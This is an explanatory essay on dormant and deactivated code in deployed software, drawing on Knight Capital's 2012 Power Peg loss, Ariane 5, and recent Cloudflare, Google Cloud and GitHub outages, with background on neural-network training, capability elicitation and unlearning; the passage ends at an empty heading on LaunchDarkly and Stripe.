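# Dormant code reactivated in deployed software, and what it suggests about latent capabilities in AI models

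## Basic terms for dormant code and trained models

Dormant code is code in a deployed software system that normal operation does not use but that can still run. Most large systems contain some. It may be an old way of calculating prices, a withdrawn feature, or a test routine left in at release. It is usually harmless, but a changed setting or an incomplete update occasionally reactivates it. This happened in 2012 at the trading firm Knight Capital, where retired trading code sent unwanted orders to the stock market.

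Developers of AI models have a problem that sounds similar. A model can learn abilities in training that its developers do not want anyone to use, so they try to disable or remove those abilities. It is hard to judge how similar the two problems are without knowing what "disabled" and "removed" mean in each field, and software engineers disagree about what the terms mean.

### A program with a feature flag

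A feature flag is a setting that decides, while a program is running, whether a particular piece of code runs. Programmers also call it a toggle or a gate. Here is an invented example from an online shop:

```
use_old = read_setting("use_old_pricing")
if use_old:
    price = old_pricing(order)
else:
    price = new_pricing(order)
```

The first line reads a value, true or false, from a settings file outside the program. `old_pricing` and `new_pricing` are functions, which are blocks of code written elsewhere in the program that run when another line calls them by name. Someone with access to the settings file can switch the shop from one pricing method to the other without editing or reinstalling the program.

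When the setting is false, `new_pricing` is running code, and every order passes through it. `old_pricing` is a simple example of dormant code. The flag disables it, but its instructions are still on the server, and changing that one setting would start it with the next order.

Now suppose a programmer replaces the opening line with `use_old = False`. The call to `old_pricing` becomes unreachable, since no setting or order can lead the program to it. ISO/IEC (2024), the international standards bodies, give almost the same example in their catalogue of programming-language vulnerabilities, in which a program sets a variable to zero and then checks whether it is zero, so the "else" branch can never run. To revive such code, someone must edit and rebuild the program, or an attacker must force the processor to jump to the leftover instructions. But another part of the shop's software may also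 call `old_pricing`, in which case this one call is unreachable while the function is still in daily use. ISO/IEC note that whether code is dead can depend on how separately compiled modules fit together, so a programmer who looks at only one file may get the wrong answer.

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the executable code that the machine runs. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes this translation as the last step in producing aircraft software. Deleting the function from the source code has no effect on a server until someone builds a new executable and installs it there. If the shop has ten servers and a technician updates only nine, the tenth still holds `old_pricing`, even though a search of the source code will not find it.

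Code can also be in the source but missing from the executable. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* points out that some compilers recognise dead code and leave it out. The same happens to commented-out code, which TU Delft's *Dead code* describes as code that developers have disabled by marking it as a comment instead of deleting it. Compilers ignore comments, so the deployed program doesn't contain this code, and it can run again only if someone removes the comment marks and rebuilds the program.

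### Dead code and deactivated code in aviation

The most careful definitions come from DO-178C, the 2011 standard for software on civil aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets the rules.

Its vocabulary goes back to the previous version, DO-178B, whose definitions Keaton (2010) quotes almost in full in *Proposed revision of XYQ*. Under those definitions, dead code both cannot run in an operational configuration of the aircraft's computer and does not trace to any requirement, meaning a written statement of what the system or its software must do. Deactivated code is in the executable by design. The designers intend it either never to run, as with an unused part of a component from an earlier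 product, or to run only in certain configurations. For example, a manufacturer might sell one navigation unit for two types of aircraft and use a hardware pin to select the code that each type needs.

DO-178C keeps this division and makes it clearer. According to Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), the new definition makes explicit that deactivated code is intentional and traces to requirements. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, attributes dead code to design errors. It also explains "extraneous code", a term not in DO-178B that means any code that does not trace to a requirement. Dead code is extraneous code that cannot run.

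The standard distinguishes deactivated code from dead code mainly by whether anyone can say what the code is for, which follows from how certification works. Developers start with requirements for the whole system, refine them into detailed requirements for each piece of software, write code to meet those, and test the result against each level. Deactivated code has a requirement to test it against and a known mechanism that keeps it off. Nobody can say what a correct result would be for dead code, because it has no requirement. Dead code may also be a sign of a more serious problem. Keaton raises the possibility that a developer believed the code was necessary and that some other error kept it from running. In that case, the aircraft lacks a behaviour that somebody thought it needed, and deleting the dead code would not restore it.

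Developers must remove extraneous code, including dead code. Pothon reports that it may stay in the source only if they show that it is absent from the executable and have procedures to keep it out of later releases. Deactivated code may stay in the executable, but developers must declare it at the planning stage, build a mechanism that prevents accidental activation, and develop the code itself to the standard. The FAA adds that this last duty had been unclear, and that some developers working under DO-178B had dealt only with the mechanism. If deactivated code is not meant to run in any configuration, developers may be able to build it to a lower level of rigour or verify it less thoroughly.

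Whether the shop's `old_pricing` is deactivated or extraneous code depends on the company's intent. If the company keeps the function as a documented fallback, with its own requirement and tests, it corresponds to deactivated code. If the company has stopped using it and nobody remembers why it is there, it is extraneous, though not dead in the strict sense, because the flag can still start it. The instructions and the flag are the same in both cases, so an engineer could not tell which applies by reading the program alone.

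### Wider uses of the same words

NASA's software engineering handbook, by contrast, treats dead and dormant code as "fundamentally the same thing" and uses "dead" for both. Its definition covers code that never runs, branches that cannot run under the current configuration, code that runs but whose result is never used, and settings the program no longer reads. By this definition, `old_pricing` is dead from the day the shop switches it off, whether or not it is documented.

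Grouping these kinds of code together makes sense because they all make a system harder to understand and raise the chance of an unexpected result. NASA also gives the same advice for all of them, which is to find the code, check that no other process depends on it, and remove it if possible. A maintenance team deciding what to clean up may need no finer distinction. But the broad usage hides how easily the code could run again. Code that cannot run under the current configuration might run if the settings change. The terms are worth separating here because accidental reactivation depends on this difference. Dormant code can still run, whereas dead code either cannot run or has no effect when it does.

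ISO/IEC's position is between the two. They describe deactivated code as "dead code that is there by intent" and ask developers to justify it in writing. They accept diagnostic routines, parts of a library that one program does not need, and code that a team has switched off but expects to need again soon. They also accept defensive code that runs only after a hardware failure, which fits poorly with their own definition of dead code as code that can never run.

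ISO/IEC also put code that people wrongly believe to be dead under the same heading, and they describe one way this mistake happens. Some languages allow several functions to share a name and choose between them by the type of data in the call. The shop might have two functions named `price`, an old one for whole numbers and a new one for decimals, and its programmers might believe that the old one is out of use. When an order arrives with a whole number in it, the language picks the closest match. The old function then calculates the bill, although no flag has changed and nobody has decided to reactivate it.

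### Dormant functions and latent faults

A dormant function is old code that once did a job. It may contain no mistake, and the harm comes from running it at the wrong time or in a system that has changed around it. A latent fault is an error in code that has not yet received the input that exposes it, even though the code may run thousands of times a day. The two are easy to confuse because both can go unnoticed for years before they cause trouble.

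One of ISO/IEC's examples of a likely programming mistake shows how this works:

```
if ((a == b) || (c = (d-1)))
```

The two vertical bars mean "or". The left side checks whether `a` equals `b`, and the right side gives `c` a new value. A programmer who writes this probably expects `c` to change every time. But if `a` equals `b`, the "or" is already true, so the program skips the right side and `c` keeps its old value. If `a` and `b` differ in every test, the line works as the programmer expected, and the fault appears only when they first match, possibly long after release.

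Dormant functions and latent faults call for different precautions. Engineers can look for a dormant function by recording which parts of a program run and investigating the rest. That method will often miss a latent fault, because the faulty line did run and produced the right result each time. A team can delete a dormant function it no longer needs, but it has to correct a faulty line it still uses. The categories can overlap, because a function that has been idle for years may also contain errors that nobody has had occasion to find.

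### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation built from many small, similar steps. Text, an image or any other input enters as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights, then adds the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative sum with zero. With that adjustment, a unit that receives 2 and 3 and has weights of 0.5 and −1 gets 1 − 3 = −2 and passes on zero. If the second weight were 0.2, it would pass on 1.6. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly have billions of weights and produce text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next.

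Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They typically start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired output, and expresses the size of the error as a single number, the loss. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. This quantity is the slope of the loss, and the rule for changing the weight is

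new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5 and should output 3 when its input is 2. It outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (1 − 3)² = 4, and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which raises the output to 2.6 and reduces the loss to 0.16. Training a language model repeats this kind of step over an enormous quantity of text, changing a great many weights at a time. The engineers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the loss, but they do not write rules of grammar or facts about chemistry into the weights. Whatever the model learns about either comes from the adjustments.

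Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, using the same procedure on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, or to make it decline certain requests. In some versions, they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than the original training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can do it.

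### Capabilities and unlearning

A capability is something a model can do to some stated standard, such as translating a letter from Danish or finding an error in a program. It is different from what the model usually does. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email yet refuse nearly every time someone asks for one.

This makes capabilities hard to measure. A model that succeeds at a fair test has the capability, but one that fails may either lack it or have it and need a different test to bring it out. Suppose a model solves few puzzles when a tester simply states them, but most of them when the prompt includes three worked solutions. The weights are the same both times, so the first result understated what the model could do. Researchers call attempts to bring out an ability elicitation, whether they use better prompts, fine-tune the model or alter its internal workings.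 A latent capability is one that stays hidden in ordinary use but shows after a small intervention of this kind. The term has little to do with latent faults, which are errors that appear only when the software receives certain inputs. A latent capability may work perfectly well, and the model's developers may or may not want it.

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or abilities. Developers may do this because of a person's request to remove private data, a copyright claim, or a worry that the model could help someone make a weapon. The most direct method is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted material, but this is very expensive for a large model, so most methods start from the existing weights. A common approach uses a forget set of examples that represent what the model should lose and a retain set of examples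 that represent what it should keep. Developers then train the model further so that its loss goes up on the forget set and stays low on the retain set.

Success on those two collections shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but not whether the ability is gone or is still present and no longer showing. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of removal to distinguish the two cases.

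## How Knight Capital's retired trading code was switched back on

Knight Capital was a trading firm in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its computers traded 397 million shares, almost none of which customers had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) is the fullest official account, and was part of a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

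### From retirement to reuse

The retired code was a function called Power Peg in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the market. SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system, such as a customer's request to buy 300 shares, and sent out one or more "child" orders to fill each of them. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the right flag could still start it.

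Power Peg depended on a counter. As the market executed child orders, another function added up the shares and told Power Peg to stop once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counting function to an earlier point in SMARS, because it wanted to use it in another application. The move left Power Peg without a working counter. Nobody noticed, since Knight did not test Power Peg again after the change. Here is the effect in a few lines of invented code:

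```
filled = 0
while filled < order.quantity:
    child = send_child_order(order)
    filled = filled + child.shares_executed
```

The `while` line repeats the two lines below it as long as its condition is true. With a parent order for 300 shares and child orders of 100, the loop runs three times and stops. If a programmer moves the last line out of the loop, `filled` stays at zero and the loop never ends. Knight's real code was surely more complicated, but the SEC describes the same behaviour.

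In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The SEC had approved the scheme on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for SMARS to handle these orders and intended it to replace Power Peg. Knight reused Power Peg's flag to start the new code. This flag was sent with each order, whereas the one in the online shop example was in a settings file.

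The SEC does not explain why Knight reused the flag. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a retelling based partly on second- or third-hand accounts from insiders, the order format had no room for new flags. That is plausible, but the retelling also says there were ten SMARS servers, while the SEC counted eight, so its details are not reliable.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. That server therefore still had Power Peg and lacked the code meant to replace it.

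### One order on two servers

Suppose a broker sends Knight a customer's order for 300 shares under the new scheme, with the flag set to "yes". If the order goes to one of the seven updated servers, the flag starts the new code, which sends child orders until the customer has 300 shares.

If the same order goes to the eighth server, the flag starts Power Peg. The server sends a child order and the market executes it, but Power Peg no longer receives the count of executed shares, so the server keeps sending more orders. Once the customer has 300 shares, any further shares belong to Knight. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this to SMARS.

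The eighth server had missed the update and still ran its old software. On 1 August, orders began arriving with a flag that had a new meaning on the other seven servers but kept its older meaning on the eighth.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs came before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to send e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The SEC notes that the orders behind the e-mails were separate from the 212 that caused the losses, but it doesn't explain why the early orders produced an error message and the later ones produced large numbers of trades.

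When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account called the 33 Account. Knight used this account for several purposes, including trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. Their monitoring tool didn't display each account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

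Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse. Those servers went back to the old code, including Power Peg, and because orders still arrived with the flag set to "yes", Power Peg started on them as well. To return safely to the old version, Knight would also have had to stop setting the flag on incoming orders. The SEC does not say when the team uninstalled the code or how many trades came from each server, so it is not possible to tell from its findings how much of the loss the rollback caused.

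Accounts differ on how the trading stopped. Seven (2014), in *Knightmare*, the best-known retelling, writes that Knight had no kill switch, but *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that someone used one at 10:15. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that the stock exchange phoned Knight at about 9:35 and called several times before deciding to cut the firm off. The SEC did not resolve these differences, but it found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

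### The size of the loss

In about 45 minutes, Power Peg processed 212 parent orders and produced some 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 executions per parent order and nearly 1,500 a second. The trades totaled 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares each.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading had also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported that much of the loss seemed to come from selling shares back at lower prices than Knight had paid. According to The Trade, the exchange cancelled trades in only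 six stocks, so Knight bore the cost of nearly all the rest.

Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes, though Knight did not know the total until it had closed its unwanted positions. The loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in those positions.

Knight first estimated its trading loss at $440 million. Its third-quarter results put the loss at $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The firm did not go bankrupt, although Seven writes that it "went bankrupt in 45-minutes". Investors bought $400 million of preferred shares on 6 August, and Knight was still trading when it merged with a competitor, Getco, in July 2013.

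The cause was unclear to outsiders at first. Knight blamed an installation of trading software. Strazzere (2012), in *Perhaps Knight Capital Should Have Tested More*, repeated a theory from the research firm Nanex that Knight had mistakenly released a test program into the live market. The SEC's findings do not support that theory, because Power Peg was an old production function.

### The SEC's findings and penalty

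The SEC charged Knight under its 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that stop mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including how it installed new software.

Most of the SEC's findings concern missing safeguards. Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving SMARS, no automatic stop tied to the firm's total exposure, and no written procedures for installing code in SMARS. The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an earlier incident. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider more broadly whether a faulty system could send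 mistaken orders.

Varma is more sceptical in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, which treats keeping Power Peg in 2003 and failing to retest it in 2005 as the two worst mistakes. Both came before the rule existed. Varma suspects that the SEC found it awkward to fine a firm $12 million because a technician had missed one server, so it added a long list of other failings, many of them unconvincing.

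### What the loss depended on

At least five conditions contributed to the loss. For each, one can ask whether the loss would still have happened without it.

If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the flag would have had nothing to start, and this loss would not have happened. The eighth server might still have mishandled the new orders in some other way, since it lacked the code for them. Knight did try to delete Power Peg in July 2012, but in the same update that reused its flag, so missing one server left the old code in place just as the flag came back into use. If Knight had deleted the code years earlier and missed a server, it would have had time to find the mistake, or a later update might have corrected it, before any order carried the flag.

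**The reused flag.** A new flag would also have prevented the loss, because the old code on the eighth server would not have read it as an instruction to start Power Peg. With a new flag, uninstalling the new code from the other seven servers would have been much safer too. Reusing the flag may have been the easiest of the five mistakes to avoid, unless the order format really had run out of space.

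If the counter had still worked after Knight moved it in 2005, the eighth server would still have started Power Peg but would have stopped when each parent order was complete. Customers' orders would have gone through an outdated function, perhaps at slightly worse prices, and Knight might have found the mistake later that day. It would have avoided almost all of the loss. Varma considers the failure to retest the code in 2005 the biggest failure and argues that firms need to test any code they leave in a system, even if nobody uses it.

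If the new code had reached all eight servers, nothing would have gone wrong when the market opened. The SEC believes a simple second check could have ensured this. Seven claims that automated installation would have avoided the error, but that is too confident, since an automatic tool can also miss a server. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes a script that did so and still reported success. Even after a complete installation, if Knight had found an unrelated fault in the new code that morning and gone back to the old version, the flag would have started Power Peg on all eight servers.

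An automatic limit on positions would not have kept Power Peg from starting, but it could have made the loss far smaller. Knight had set a $2 million limit on positions in the 33 Account, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that level might have acted almost at once. A limit that low might have interrupted ordinary business, because the account also held other positions. But even a stop at $100 million would have taken effect in about 40 seconds at the average rate. If the loss had again been 7% of the position, it would have been about $7 million.

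One of Knight's existing controls limited the prices of orders, but it didn't cover the 212 parent orders, which had arrived before the market opened. It would not have helped much anyway, because the main fault was in the number of orders. A more useful check would have compared the number of shares leaving SMARS with the number in each parent order, and stopped further orders when more shares were leaving than the parent order specified. The SEC gives a check of this kind as an example of what Knight lacked.

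Varma disputes this, arguing that the router should not need to recheck an order that other parts of the system have already checked, just as a program does not ask for a customer's password at every step. The comparison does not fit this case well, because the parent orders were correct when they reached SMARS and the error arose inside it. No earlier check could have caught the error, and SMARS was the last part of Knight's system before the market.

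### Allspaw's objection

John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about failures in large websites, objects to using the SEC's findings to explain the accident. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, he argues that a regulator's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules required, whereas explaining an accident means finding out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. A statement such as "they failed to check the eighth server" describes something that didn't happen and doesn't explain why the technician believed the work was complete.

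Allspaw's second concern is that knowing the outcome distorts how people judge earlier decisions. He asks whether anyone would think Knight equally careless if it had lost $1,000. The SEC found that Knight's controls were not "reasonably designed", but Allspaw suspects nobody would have said so the day before. The e-mails look like an obvious warning now, but he asks whether staff had seen such messages before and learned to ignore them. He also points out that going back to the last working version is a normal response to trouble after an update.

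*Counterfactuals are not causality* (Nygard, 2021) similarly argues that something that did not happen cannot cause anything, so an explanation should take the form "because X, then Y". *The problem with counterfactuals* (Surfing Complexity, 2019) gives an example very close to the Knight e-mails, in which a team would supposedly have found a problem if it had paid attention to e-mail alerts.

The objection works well against claims about the people involved. The SEC gives no account from the technician, so there is no good basis for calling that person careless. There is also no good basis for calling the rollback foolish, since the team did not know that the old version would misread the new orders.

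It works less well against claims about the software. "With a new flag, the eighth server would not have started Power Peg" describes what a program does with a given input. An engineer with the old code could test it, and it does not imply that anyone at Knight should have known. Ruiz-Tagle notes that several formal methods of accident analysis rely on this kind of reasoning, in which investigators ask whether an accident would have happened without some factor. Most of the conditions at Knight also fit Nygard's preferred form. For example, the eighth server started Power Peg because the code was there and the order carried its flag. The missing limit is harder to describe this way because it was an absence.

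Allspaw's own view of accidents also relies on counterfactuals. In *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012), he rejects the search for a single root cause and agrees with the safety researcher Richard Cook that failures in complex systems have several necessary causes. A cause is necessary if the failure would not have happened without it. The four conditions other than the missing limit were each necessary for a loss of anything like this size.

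Hindsight is also a weaker objection when a standard already existed. A Kitchen Soap reader signing as JC pointed out that the SEC had required limits at the point of market access since 2010. Allspaw replied, correctly, that the rule let firms decide what limit was "appropriate". But Knight had chosen a limit for the 33 Account and had not connected it to anything that could stop trading.

Cook, commenting on the same post, went further than Allspaw. He thought that no account written after an accident could be free of bias, including the kind of investigation Allspaw wanted. If he is right, the bias in the SEC's account is a reason to read it carefully but not to set it aside. Allspaw also complained that the SEC had not explored why Knight moved the counting function in 2005. The account does give part of the reason, which is that Knight wanted to use the function in another application,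 but this is in a passage on rule violations that Allspaw left out of his annotated copy.

Surfing Complexity's *What could we have done differently?* (2021) recommends asking what a team would do if it saw similar symptoms again, possibly from a different cause. At Knight, a rule against rollbacks would be a poor answer, because rolling back is often the right response to a bad update. Checking before each update whether the older version can still handle the orders the rest of the system will send would be more useful.

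## Other failures caused by leftover or never-run code

In a true reactivation, code runs in live use, goes out of use, and later runs again, as Power Peg did at Knight Capital. Several well-known failures look similar but involved either an old function that had never stopped running or new code that had never run before. The distinction matters because deleting old code can only prevent failures that old code causes.

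### A function that never stopped: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a software routine that had no purpose after liftoff.

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, one active and one backup, which measured its orientation and movement for the main computer. Before launch, each unit ran an alignment routine that worked out which way was down and which way was north, assuming the rocket was standing still. The routine's results were meaningless in flight, but it kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, a period that included about the first 40 seconds of flight.

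On earlier Ariane rockets, keeping the alignment routine running let the ground crew restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last few seconds. Without this feature, normal alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the launch window might close. The crew used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumes that engineers were unwilling to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

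The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program held it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the bias stayed well below this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and after about 37 seconds the bias exceeded the limit.

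A programmer can protect such a conversion with a check like this invented one:

```
if bias > 32767:
    bias = 32767
stored = to_16_bit(bias)
```

Here, a value that is too large becomes the largest that fits, and the program keeps running. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity and believed those values could not grow too large. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory.

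The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. This rule suits random hardware faults, which are unlikely to occur in two units at the same moment, but both units ran the same software and were measuring the same flight. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, when the alignment routine had about ten seconds left to run. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

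The Board's first recommendation was to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software function in flight unless it is needed. Following that rule would have saved the rocket, but so would several other measures. The Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the problem. The project had planned to include the real units in its full simulations but dropped the idea in 1992. The European Space Agency's published list, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, also includes identifying every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it will receive. That item covers more than the rule about unneeded functions, because a similar assumption could have done equal damage in a function the flight did need.

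The alignment routine in Ariane 5 was a leftover but was never dormant, so the failure was not a reactivation. The routine contained a fault that Ariane 4's gentler trajectory had kept hidden. The rocket needed the routine before launch, so the engineers needed to stop it earlier rather than delete it.

Google had a similar problem in December 2020, when many of its services failed for about an hour. According to the company's explanation, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2020), Google had moved the service that manages user IDs to a new system for allocating storage in October but left parts of the old system in place. Those parts wrongly reported that the service was using no storage. Removing them during the move would probably have prevented the outage.

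### A switch-off that caused an outage: Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks malicious requests. On 5 December 2025, its engineers caused an outage by turning off an unused tool. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day.

The engineers were responding to a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's servers hold part of each request in memory while they inspect it, and the engineers were raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so that the servers could catch attacks on the flaw. During this gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new filtering rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers disabled it through a configuration system that sent changes to every server within seconds.

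They did this with a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. Each of Cloudflare's rules has an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a further set of rules, and Cloudflare used a rule of this type to run its test rules. Engineers had used the killswitch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. This simplified and partly invented code shows what went wrong:

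```
if not rule.switched_off:
    rule.execute = run_test_rules()

if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = collect_results()
```

Normally, the first two lines run the test rules and create an object, `rule.execute`, to hold information about the run, and the last two lines store the results in it. When an engineer applies the killswitch, the program correctly skips the test rules, so it never creates the object. But the rule's action is still "execute", so the program goes on to the last line and tries to store results in the missing object. It stops with an error, and the visitor gets an error page.

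The failure affected customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used its managed ruleset. They accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic, and almost every request to their sites failed. Cloudflare reversed the change and restored service after about 25 minutes.

The program ran the faulty line whenever an "execute" rule finished normally, but nobody had tried that line in combination with the killswitch. The error was another latent fault, which had been in the code for many years until switching off a different piece of software exposed it. Switching off a function puts the rest of the system into a new configuration that needs testing just as a new feature does, although people often assume that a function is harmless when it is off.

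Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends killswitches but accepts that every feature meant to improve reliability also adds complexity and new ways to fail. Cloudflare kept using such controls, and in 2026 it announced a system that can release configuration changes gradually, including control flags like the one behind the December outage, and reverse them automatically if servers show signs of trouble.

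### New code on its first run: Google Cloud and GitHub

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began with code that was only two weeks old. Ventrata, a company that uses Google Cloud, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's usage limits. Engineers installed the new version one region at a time to catch problems early. But the new code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the installation, so the gradual rollout never tested it.

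On 12 June a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the policy, tried to use a missing value, and crashed. It then kept restarting and crashing.

Google had built an off switch into the new code, which it called a red button. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had disabled the new code everywhere within 40. Most regions then recovered, but in one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

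The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes calls this "dormant code", which is accurate because the code was installed, idle and able to run. But it had never been used, so this was a first activation, not a reactivation. A policy of deleting unused code would not have helped, because Google had just added the feature and intended to use it.

Google's report attributes the crash to code that didn't handle missing values and had no feature flag. Google argues that with a flag, engineers would have caught the problem in staging, a test environment used before release. That seems too confident, because turning the feature on in staging would have exposed the crash only if staging also contained a policy with blank fields. A flag might still have confined the crash to regions where Google had already turned the feature on. A simple check for missing values would have prevented it.

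GitHub, which hosts software projects, did use a flag, but the flag did not cover all of the new code. On 23 April 2026, the service began to undo some of its customers' work when it merged pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes, into the main version of a project. This happened when customers used a queue to merge several pull requests as a group and chose to squash each one, which combines its changes into a single change.

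In an analysis quoted by The Stack (2026), GitHub attributes the fault to new code that changed how the system chose the starting point for a merge. The code was part of an unreleased feature, and engineers meant to keep it off with a flag. But "the gating was incomplete", and a flag works only if every route to the code checks it.

A merge that compares changes against the wrong starting version can erase work without producing an error. Suppose a project sets a price of 10 and a tax of 2. Anna's pull request changes the price to 12, and Ben's changes the tax to 3. Ben started from the original version, so his copy still has a price of 10. To merge Ben's work after Anna's, the system should compare both copies with the original. Anna changed only the price and Ben changed only the tax, so the result is a price of 12 and a tax of 3. If the system uses Anna's finished version as the starting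 point instead, Ben appears to have changed the price from 12 back to 10. The merge then erases Anna's change and produces a price of 10 and a tax of 3.

GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 projects. Its chief operating officer had earlier put the number at 2,804, about 0.07% of the more than 4 million merged that day. GitHub still had every change stored, but the main versions of the affected projects were wrong, and it could not safely repair all of them automatically.

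Google's fault was easier to notice than GitHub's. Google's code crashed, and engineers were investigating within two minutes. GitHub's code kept running but produced wrong results. According to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), the bad merges began at 16:05 UTC, and the first public notice appeared at 19:50. GitHub's automated monitoring missed the fault because the service was still available, so the company learned of it from customers.

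### Code that outsiders switched on

Outsiders can also activate disabled code if they have a copy of the software. In October 2004 the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* went on sale with an unfinished sexual mini-game on the disc. The developers had cut it from play but left its code there "in wrapped form", according to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc. and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006). The industry's ratings board did not know about the mini-game, and its published rules at the time did not require companies to disclose content that players could reach only by modifying the code.

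In June 2005, two days after the PC version came out, a programmer posted a small program called "Hot Coffee" that made the mini-game playable. Within weeks, console players found ways to reach it. The board changed the game's rating from "Mature" to "Adults Only", and many national retailers stopped selling it. When the FTC announced a settlement, it reported that the publisher put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million.

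The companies first released a patch that disabled the Hot Coffee mini-game, but it worked only on copies whose owners installed it. They later published a second edition with the mini-game removed, so a program that only unlocked hidden content would have had nothing to unlock. The mini-game had never been part of normal play, so unlocking it was not a reactivation. Hot Coffee is still the clearest case for deletion, because the companies had no use for the code and could not control the discs after selling them.

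### Returning to older code: LaunchDarkly and Stripe

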